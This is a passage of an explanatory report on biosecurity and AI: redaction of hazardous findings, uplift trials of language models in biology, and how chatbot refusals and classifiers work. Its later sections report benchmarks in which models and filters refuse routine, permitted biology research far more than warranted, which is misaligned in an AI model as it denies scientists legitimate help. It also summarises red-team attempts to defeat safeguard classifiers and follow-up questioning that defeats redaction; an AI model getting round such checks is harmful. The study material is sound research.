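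An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling in the summer of 2015. Fouchier had received the permit he asked for, so there was no harm to put right, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a permit for a paper. Van der Bruggen said that most people involved assumed the old rules still applied, and that a scientist who objected would have to sue before applying for a permit.

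It was also unclear whether a permit would be needed for a conference talk or for a paper in a European journal, which readers abroad could download within minutes. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (Van der Bruggen, 2015) still described a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis that August.

The permit system also gave the government only two choices, to let Fouchier export the whole paper or to forbid it. Enemark proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete results to named recipients. To avoid suspicion that it was hiding weapons research, a country issuing such a permit would also give the results to every state in the treaty banning biological weapons. This would address the diplomatic problem that helped defeat redaction in 2012, but it would give the details to many governments, including some that the export rules might be meant to keep them from.

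### Botulinum: a restriction with a stated end

In the H5N1 dispute, nobody had said what would make it safe to release the missing details later. After the two papers had appeared, NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) suggested that it might be right to delay releasing a finding until countermeasures, such as vaccines or drugs, had been developed or tested and were widely available.

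In October 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that a sample from a sick infant contained what seemed to be a new type, which they called type H, of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work well against it, so the researchers consulted federal agencies and agreed with the journal to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence from their two papers until an effective treatment was available. By 2015, government scientists had found that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin, and the sequence was public.

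The new toxin suited redaction much better than H5N1 did, although Ehrlich listed it among the cases likely to repeat the troubles of H5N1. The authors could remove one item, the sequence, and still warn doctors that the toxin existed. One laboratory had found the toxin in one patient, so nobody else was likely to have the sequence. Government laboratories could still study the toxin and test treatments, and no other country had supplied the sample in return for a share of the results.

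The agreement also tied the restriction to whether a treatment worked, which an experiment could test. An effective treatment would reduce both the damage an attacker could do and the reason for secrecy. A similar condition for H5N1 would have been harder to write. NSABB judged the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread outbreak. Building up enough vaccine could take years, and by then the virus might have evolved so that the vaccine no longer matched it.

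Because the published papers left out the sequence, other toxin researchers could not use them to check how new the toxin was. It turned out to be less novel than its discoverers had thought. If more laboratories had seen the sequence at the start, someone might have realised sooner that hospitals already had a treatment. This supports sharing withheld details widely among trusted experts, though not necessarily publishing them.

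### Leaving details out of an AI's answers

An AI that only answers questions can redact too. A chatbot asked about the H5N1 dispute can explain who voted for what, and why, without describing how anyone made the viruses. This is often more useful than refusing, since most people who ask want the history or the policy.

Redaction is harder for a chatbot than for a paper, however, because users can ask the chatbot about what it left out. Suppose a chatbot will say that a certain bicycle lock is weak but not how to open it. If a user then asks what the manufacturer changed in the next model, an honest answer to that harmless question could reveal the flaw. To withhold the detail, the system has to recognise every question whose answer would supply it, including questions that look unrelated. It also has to do this in every conversation. A system that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 would still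 reveal the detail about ten times in 10,000 requests.

Users can infer from a gap in an otherwise full answer that the missing step is probably important. Developers can reduce this problem by leaving out more than the dangerous detail, but then students and doctors lose more of the useful answer.

Capable models also weaken the redaction of scientific papers. The participants in Geneva thought that knowledgeable scientists could fill the gaps in the H5N1 papers, which in 2012 still left some protection against other readers. A model that reasons well about biology could give those readers some of the missing expertise, even if its training data did not contain the removed details. An editor who redacts a paper today therefore has to consider what a reader could work out with an AI's help, and that will change as models improve.

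Withholding details also often protects less when an AI developer does it than when a journal does. The California researchers held the only known copy of their sequence, so withholding it kept it from nearly everyone. Much of what a chatbot might withhold is already in print or available from another company's system. Leaving it out can still slow an attacker, but this differs from redaction in NSABB's sense because the attacker can find the information elsewhere. The botulinum papers are a closer comparison when a model produces something new, such as an unpublished design. The developer may then be able to keep it from spreading, provided the model does not produce it again for someone else.

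In 2012, the biggest practical obstacle to redaction was getting the details to the people who needed them. AI companies could do this more easily, since they can already give vetted customers fuller answers than the public gets. But they would still have to decide who should qualify. A company that gave full answers to American laboratories and partial ones to Indonesian laboratories would invite the same complaint that NSABB faced, especially if the Indonesian laboratories had supplied some of the data.

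AI so far has only a loose counterpart to a condition for ending the restriction. When Anthropic added stronger biology safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the step precautionary and provisional because it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. The company could therefore relax the safeguards if tests showed that the model was less dangerous than feared. That condition depends on what the model can do, and newer models tend to know more, so each generation is less likely to meet it. The botulinum condition depended instead on medical defences, which can improve while the hazard stays the same.

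A developer could copy the botulinum agreement more closely by withholding details about a particular toxin until hospitals had an effective treatment. This seems practical for a narrow hazard, but it would be much harder for the broad subjects that developers tend to restrict, such as ways of making microbes more harmful, because no single vaccine or drug would make the whole subject safe.

Another possible condition for releasing a detail is that it has become freely available elsewhere. This is sensible for a fact in every textbook, since withholding it inconveniences honest users and protects hardly anyone. As a general rule it would be dangerous, because one careless company's chatbot could make a detail "available" and give every other company a reason to release it. A developer using this condition would need to avoid counting rival systems' answers as public availability, and to check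 whether an unskilled person could easily find and recognise the detail.

Lifting a restriction is easier to reverse for a chatbot than for a journal, unless the model has open weights. If a treatment stopped working, the company could withhold the detail again, though people who had already asked would still have it.

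## Uplift: what an answer adds to what is already public

Withholding an answer achieves little if the person who wants it can easily get it elsewhere. This is why the most common defence of a hazardous paper is that its contents were already public. Supporters of the milk-supply, bird flu and horsepox papers all argued this in some form, and people defend AI models the same way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US government commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon because they offered nothing "beyond what is already available on the internet".

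The defence is right to compare a chatbot's answers with what is already public. If a chatbot only repeats the first result of a web search, removing it protects nobody. But people can't always use information that is public. Someone with a broken boiler can find thousands of pages about boilers, many of them wrong or about a different boiler, and still need a plumber. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the pandemic-risk nonprofit SecureBio, saw a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting the information already put together, and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces.

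How much difference it makes is something researchers can measure, at least in part.

### Defining uplift

The measure is called uplift:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate with the other sources open to the person.

If 5% of people can finish a task using the internet, and 15% can when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Anyone who says a chatbot's answers are "already public" is in effect claiming that its uplift is close to zero.

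Researchers often report a ratio instead, which in this case is threefold. Ratios are useful for comparing studies but can mislead about danger, since a rise from one in a million to three in a million is also threefold. Estimating harm requires the difference, along with two numbers that no uplift trial provides:

expected extra harm = number of people trying × uplift × damage per success.

Suppose a chatbot gives advice on opening bicycle locks to ten skilled thieves and 5,000 amateurs. All the figures are invented.

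| Group | People trying | Success without the chatbot | Success with it | Uplift | Extra thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled thieves | 10 | 40% | 70% | 30 points | 3 |
| Amateurs | 5,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 points | 10 |

The chatbot helps each skilled thief 150 times as much as it helps each amateur, but the amateurs account for most of the extra thefts. An experiment would need more than 20,000 amateurs to detect their uplift reliably. If only 500 amateurs were trying, they would account for just one extra theft, and the skilled thieves would be the bigger problem. Even with more amateurs, the skilled thieves might be the bigger problem if they stole much more expensive bicycles.

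A chatbot could also change how many people try. If it made theft look feasible to another 1,000 amateurs, amateurs would steal 24 bicycles in total instead of the original ten, and the newcomers would commit four of the 14 extra thefts. Trials miss this effect because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

The result also depends on what counts as another source. Suppose five companies offer equally good chatbots that each raise the success rate from 5% to 15%. Each chatbot has an uplift of 10 percentage points over the internet alone but zero if the other four are already available, so every company can truthfully say, on the second comparison, that its own product makes no difference.

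### The first trials

Early research on biological uplift is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots to help plan a biological attack, and the researchers warned that such systems could make very dangerous agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift.

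Two studies in 2024 compared people who had the internet and a language model with people who had only the internet. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, randomly assigned 45 people with varied expertise to one of these two conditions and had them plan a hypothetical attack. Experts' scores for the plans did not differ significantly. OpenAI tested its model GPT-4 with 50 people holding biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

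By 2025, similar trials had found a difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude 4 models as well as the internet scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic presented this as an update to the earlier finding of no difference. Better models are a plausible reason for the change, though Anthropic had also removed Claude's safeguards for the trials.

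In all these studies, success meant a good score on written work. Nobody tried to carry out a plan, and one that scored well might still fail in a laboratory.

### What a model knows

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, came closer to laboratory work. Its questions are about working out what has gone wrong with an experiment and what to do about it, a skill virologists usually learn from experience. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

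Götting, whose team was shocked by the result, suggested that people may call such knowledge "tacit", meaning hard to put into words, because they need years of practice to remember and connect so many scattered facts, while a language model can connect them without that practice. If that is right, much of the knowledge that only experts seemed to have was already published, but across too many sources for anyone to use.

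However, the test measures what a model can answer, while uplift depends on what a person can do with the answer. A doctor on the telephone may know how to treat an injury, but the caller may still panic and get it wrong.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult computer-based problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

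After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and their success rate was about three and a half times as high. On the virology test, the internet group scored 5.1% and the assisted group 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

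This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the "already public" defence. The internet group could look anything up and had plenty of time, but still got about 95% of the questions wrong.

One exception was a long virology problem, on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%, which was not a meaningful difference. For this problem, the researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to interpret the right source rather than find it. If so, a model may help novices largely by picking out the few public sources that matter. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

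The study has other weaknesses. Just ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions, while another 47 did the programming and longer problems. Some had tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most people would.

Even so, the models alone often outscored the novices they assisted. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Participants tended to do better when they deferred to the model, but they could not easily tell when to defer. When assisted participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses one mark on a test may waste a week and a batch of materials in a laboratory.

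### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The funders, which included an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over the design.

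The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block hazardous exchanges. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. Their five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence but did not involve making anything dangerous. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

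The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Taken at face value, the uplift was slightly negative.

Other results favored the AI group. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the AI group finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

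Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so asking more questions was apparently not enough to improve results.

The researchers had asked specialists and experienced forecasters to predict the result, and it surprised most of them. They had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. A member of the research team, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

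### What a null result leaves open

They had reason to, but a trial can find "no significant difference" even when there is a real one. A trial estimates an effect from a limited number of people, so chance can push the estimate up or down. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

In the Active Site trial, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The models might have seriously hindered novices or more than doubled their chances of success. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

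The researchers had planned for much easier tasks, on which they expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also combines all five tasks in a single statistical model, which suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it carries less weight than the main result. The paper calls the overall pattern a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems fair. The top of the range makes a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely for models of that generation, at least among novices working under those conditions.

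Smaller trials can rule out much less. If each person has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that nobody succeeds in a group of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When the true success rate is one novice in ten, a group of ten still has no successes 35% of the time. If none of the ten succeed, a researcher can rule out only true rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. With a hundred people and no successes, that limit falls to 3%.

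Developers nevertheless draw firm conclusions from very small groups. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a study this small could easily miss an uplift that mattered, and comparing two models with each other doesn't show how much either adds to what is already on the internet.

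It is also hard to say how large an uplift must be to matter. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if novices are only part of the threat. If they accounted for a quarter of the existing risk, for example, and the risk from them grew fivefold while everything else stayed the same, the total would double.

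### Models since the trials

These results are for models that companies have since replaced. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the trial's main models were about a year old. The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's transcripts and notebooks to find out how much of the failure the models caused. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method at a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

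But many participants had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. Only those 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41%. The models had often given bad advice at the stage where a text-based system should be most useful.

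If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. Still, they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Both changes should help novices especially, because they ask worse questions and are less able to spot a wrong answer.

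Developers' own tests have become closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including the kinds of ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers leave out. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

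The 2025 trial found that a model's higher test score does not automatically mean that novices using it perform better. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of such tests by a researcher with long experience in biodefence, is largely about the gap between what they measure and an estimate of actual risk. But the trial does not show that current models are safe either. No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the models of late 2026, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable ones.

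### How much does hands-on skill protect?

Many sceptics expect the next trial to find little uplift too, because laboratory work depends on skills that text does not teach. A written procedure may not tell a beginner what healthy cells look like or how firmly to press a pipette. The popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial fits this view, because videos show things that a chatbot can only describe.

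Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, they estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping equipment sterile | days with supervision, weeks without |
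| Following a procedure in order and on time | weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the easier routes to misuse mostly require basic skills from the top of this list, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022.

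They also separate three kinds of unwritten knowledge. Some of it experts could write down but seldom do. Some is physical skill, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest is spread across a team whose members each know different parts of the work. An answer-only system is best placed to supply the first kind, because it can gather hints scattered over many documents. It can do little to supply the second beyond suggesting how to practise, and it can fill in for an absent colleague only if the colleague's contribution was advice.

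The results of the Active Site trial partly support each side. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. In an earlier Anthropic pilot with only eight participants and fairly basic procedures, everyone also did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Yet about 94% of the Active Site trial's 153 participants failed to complete the whole core sequence in eight weeks. Basic skills seem to be a weak barrier, while combining them in a long process with little room for error is a much stronger one.

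If novices can learn basic skills from videos, misuse becomes easier in general, but an AI can add less because the success rate without it is already high. Answers should add the most when a novice can do the manual work but doesn't know what to do next or why the last attempt failed. Models have been improving quickly at both problems.

### Materials, organisation and motive

Peppin and colleagues have a broader objection, which does not depend on how well a model explains laboratory work. Causing harm with biology takes a series of stages, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and an attacker needs materials, equipment, money, time and the ability to avoid being caught as well as information. The researchers found in 2024 that no study had connected access to a model's answers with success at the later stages. They thought the fears rested on weak threat models, or accounts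 of who would cause the harm and how. They recommended studying all the stages instead of only testing models' knowledge of biology.

That description of the evidence was fair at the time, and the criticism is still relevant. Active Site's trial covered the laboratory stages, but participants were given the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a successful participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a real project alone.

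Even in a chain of difficult stages, help with one stage raises the overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has five independent stages, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each. The overall chance is one in 100,000. If a model doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance doubles to two in 100,000. If it doubles the chance at three stages, the overall chance rises eightfold. The difficulty of the other stages keeps the absolute numbers small, which is reassuring when few people are trying. But the chain would make answers irrelevant only if at least one stage were practically impossible even with the system's help.

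Organisation may be such a stage for a lone amateur, but it also depends partly on knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It might have killed far more if it had not planned the attack badly. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side, and most tests of models concentrate on the laboratory.

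Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, raised the question of motive. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Having the skills does not make people want to use them. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that very few people try, which limits the expected harm from any given uplift. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an AI system gives the skills to people who already have the motive, because few would-be attackers complete the several years of work a doctorate takes. Batalis thought that so few cases made it hard to tell whether the real barrier was knowledge or something else.

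Novices may not be the right people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a resentful virologist, than about novices. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed and help with problems. They also expect organised groups to be better than individuals at turning information into results. A modest relative uplift for people who already succeed fairly often could add more expected harm than a large one for people who almost never do. Trials with experts are harder to run because there are fewer people to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

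The International AI Safety Report 2026, published shortly before the Active Site results, takes a position between the two camps. It says that models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions but leaves open how much protection material obstacles still offer. The trial seemed to support that caution, though the later analysis of the models' mistakes suggests that the practical obstacles were smaller than the trial's headline result implied.

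### What a paper cannot do

Even a model limited to what published papers contain could answer follow-up questions, and this is Anthropic's main reply to the defence that the information is already public.

The study of computer-based tasks supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most of the tests, the assisted novices kept improving, while the internet group's scores hardly changed because the group had gained most of what it would from searching fairly early.

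The laboratory trial supports it less. Its participants asked many follow-up questions, sending the models an average of 23 messages a day, but still did no better on the main measure. Follow-up questions help only when the user can describe the problem and the model's answer is right. In 2025, novices often failed to describe the problem, and the models often gave wrong answers. Around 40% of the AI group never sent a model a picture, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. These limits are not permanent, because people are getting used to asking models for help, and the models have become more accurate and better at interpreting poor questions.

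Models may also begin to give answers that are not already public. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This is close to the kind of answer that Scientist AI would give, and OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which ideas are worth pursuing. A model that did this well could save an attacker from testing ideas that would fail, and nobody could defend its answers on the grounds that they were already public.

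## Refusal: judging each answer as it is asked for

A developer can have the system refuse to give an answer that would add something dangerous to what is already public. This is like reviewing a paper before publication, except that a chatbot's safeguards screen one answer for one person, while that person waits. Journal reviewers may take weeks to decide whether a finding should go out to everyone.

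### How a system refuses

Companies usually combine three safeguards. One is post-training, in which developers reward the model for declining certain requests, and it learns to decline similar ones.

Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads questions and answers and blocks the exchanges it judges hazardous. It can catch an answer that the model should have declined to write. Running a powerful classifier on everything would take a lot of computation, so Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to the computation required.

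Companies also monitor accounts. Software and staff review flagged conversations, sometimes weeks of them, and the company can then ban the user, look for linked accounts or tell the police. This review provides much more context than a single exchange, but by then the user has read the answers.

A locksmith's shop might work in a similar way. The assistant declines to teach a stranger how to open a particular lock, and a colleague at the till checks each purchase. The owner later goes through the month's receipts looking for odd customers, and knows more than either of them, but only after the sales have been made.

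Determined users sometimes get past all of these safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the two-stage system. No attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is a good result, though an attack that got such answers to seven of the eight would not have counted as a success.

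A classifier can also block hazardous answers only in the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier.

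### The editor and the filter

An editor deciding whether to print a hazardous paper can read the whole paper, which carries its authors' names and institution. The editor can look up their earlier work, write to them with questions and ask experts for advice. NSABB spent more than five weeks on the two bird flu papers before it first advised the journals.

A filter receives a few sentences and cannot check who sent them or what project they belong to. A research project may take hundreds of conversations, and perhaps none of them alone would show its purpose.

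The filter's decision is also more final in practice. When a filter flags a question, the user normally gets no answer and rarely has anyone to argue with. At a journal, a flag only means that somebody will look more closely, and the author can argue with the editor.

The filter has one advantage over editors, who see research when it is finished. Scientists ask chatbots for help while they are still planning experiments and writing grant applications, so a refusal at that stage comes before there is a result to suppress.

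### One harmful question in a million

Suppose people ask a system 100 million questions, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the innocent ones. The figures are invented, but a filter with these error rates would be very accurate.

| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 99 | 1 |
| Innocent questions | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

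Only about one blocked question in 1,000 is harmful. Harmful questions are so rare that wrongly blocking even a tiny share of harmless ones means blocking far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Likewise, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results are false alarms.

In general, let *h* be the share of questions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of innocent questions that it wrongly blocks. Then

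share of blocked questions that are harmful = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*w*).

Catching every harmful question would barely change this figure, because *c* is already close to its maximum of 1. Only a much lower *w* would help. For half of blocked questions to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one innocent question in a million.

This is one reason to use two stages. If the first check, which takes little compute, flags 1% of innocent questions and the stronger classifier then blocks 1% of those, the number of innocent questions blocked falls from 100,000 to 10,000. But a harmful question is now blocked only if both stages flag it. If each stage catches 99% of the harmful questions that reach it, about two of the 100 get through instead of one.

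Cunningham et al. measured their system's refusal rate on real traffic at 0.05%. At that rate, 100 million questions would lead to 50,000 refusals, presumably almost all of innocent questions.

A thousand wrong refusals for each right one may be justified, depending on how often harmful answers lead to attacks. Suppose each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of someone's time. Stopping one harmful question then wastes about 170 hours. If one harmful answer in 10,000 led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the attack killed 1,000 people, each question stopped would save a tenth of a life on average. Counting forty years for each life, that is about 35,000 hours, far more than the refusals waste. If only one harmful answer in ten million led to such an attack, each question stopped would save about 35 hours, which is less than the refusals waste.

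Nobody knows which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, so developers are in much the same position as reviewers weighing a paper. Ten minutes is also too low an estimate of the loss from some refusals, since a laboratory that gives up on a vaccine project could lose much more.

Monitoring ought to help, since a person with a harmful project will probably ask about it more than once, but its value is limited because wrongful blocks do not fall at random. Suppose they did, and the 100 million questions came from 20 million people who asked five each. The chance that an innocent person would be blocked three times or more would be about one in 100 million, so three blocks on one account would be a strong warning. In practice, a virologist uses the vocabulary of virology every day and may set off the filter every day too. The accounts with the most blocks would therefore include many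 people whose job is to study dangerous microbes, along with any attackers.

### Wrongful refusal in biology

The average refusal rate across all traffic hides this concentration because most people ask chatbots about other things, such as recipes, homework and computer code. If one question in 100 concerned infectious disease or toxins, and all the refusals were in that group, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% within the group. If only one question in 1,000 did, the rate within the group would be 50%.

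Tests on biological questions find much higher refusal rates. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models 141 research prompts about protein design in May 2026. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on different targets. The target was a human protein in the harmless version, and a toxin or a target from an agent under special government control in the riskiest. The models' refusal rates on the same 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

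That range includes the riskier prompts, so it does not measure only wrongful refusal, but it does show that developers have no common view. The company that made a model predicted how often it refused, but the country it came from did not. Anthropic's models were especially strict, and 99.8% of their outright refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give a few standard responses instead of reasoning about each case.

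Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured that ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that sorts perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting any better at detecting the dual-use prompts, which suggests that it had mainly become stricter with harmless work.

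These scores should be interpreted with some care, because the test sorts prompts by what is on official lists. A prompt in the riskiest group might ask for a molecule that binds to a toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. A model could score well by recognising listed names, a method that has already worked poorly in biology. A simple count of refusals also misses partial help given with warnings, which half of the 18 models in one comparison gave on the riskiest prompts.

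Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, avoided relying on names. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional tasks that looked ordinary but had a hazard hidden in the attached data. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

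Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked requests before the model worked on them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology.

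The routine tasks fared worse partly because of how the test was designed. They often contained alarming vocabulary, while the authors had written the hazardous ones to avoid it. In ordinary use, some people with harmful aims will state them plainly, and a filter that reacts to words will catch them. The test is therefore better evidence that filters have trouble detecting hazards the wording does not reveal than of how they perform in ordinary use. The test also used agents on long tasks, where a single refusal can end the work, whereas a person in a chat can ask something else.

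When Wintermute and colleagues asked some models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. However, filters had blocked so many requests that few of these judgements could be counted. If the gain is real, developers might do better to have a model examine each request before a filter is applied, though this would take more time and money.

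Journals had already published work like the routine tasks, so refusing those tasks is stricter than the journals were. Some of these refusals may still be right, because journals have kept almost nothing out of print and a chatbot may help a beginner more than a paper does. But a biologist has reason to be annoyed if a chatbot won't help analyse the results of a method that anyone can read in a journal.

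Weidener and colleagues report that, in their own work, one company's model would give a useful reply to a prompt that another's flatly refused within the same week, on tasks the field considers routine. They also cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task. Both research teams work at companies in this field, which stand to gain from fewer refusals, so their complaints deserve some skepticism, though their measurements are harder to dismiss.

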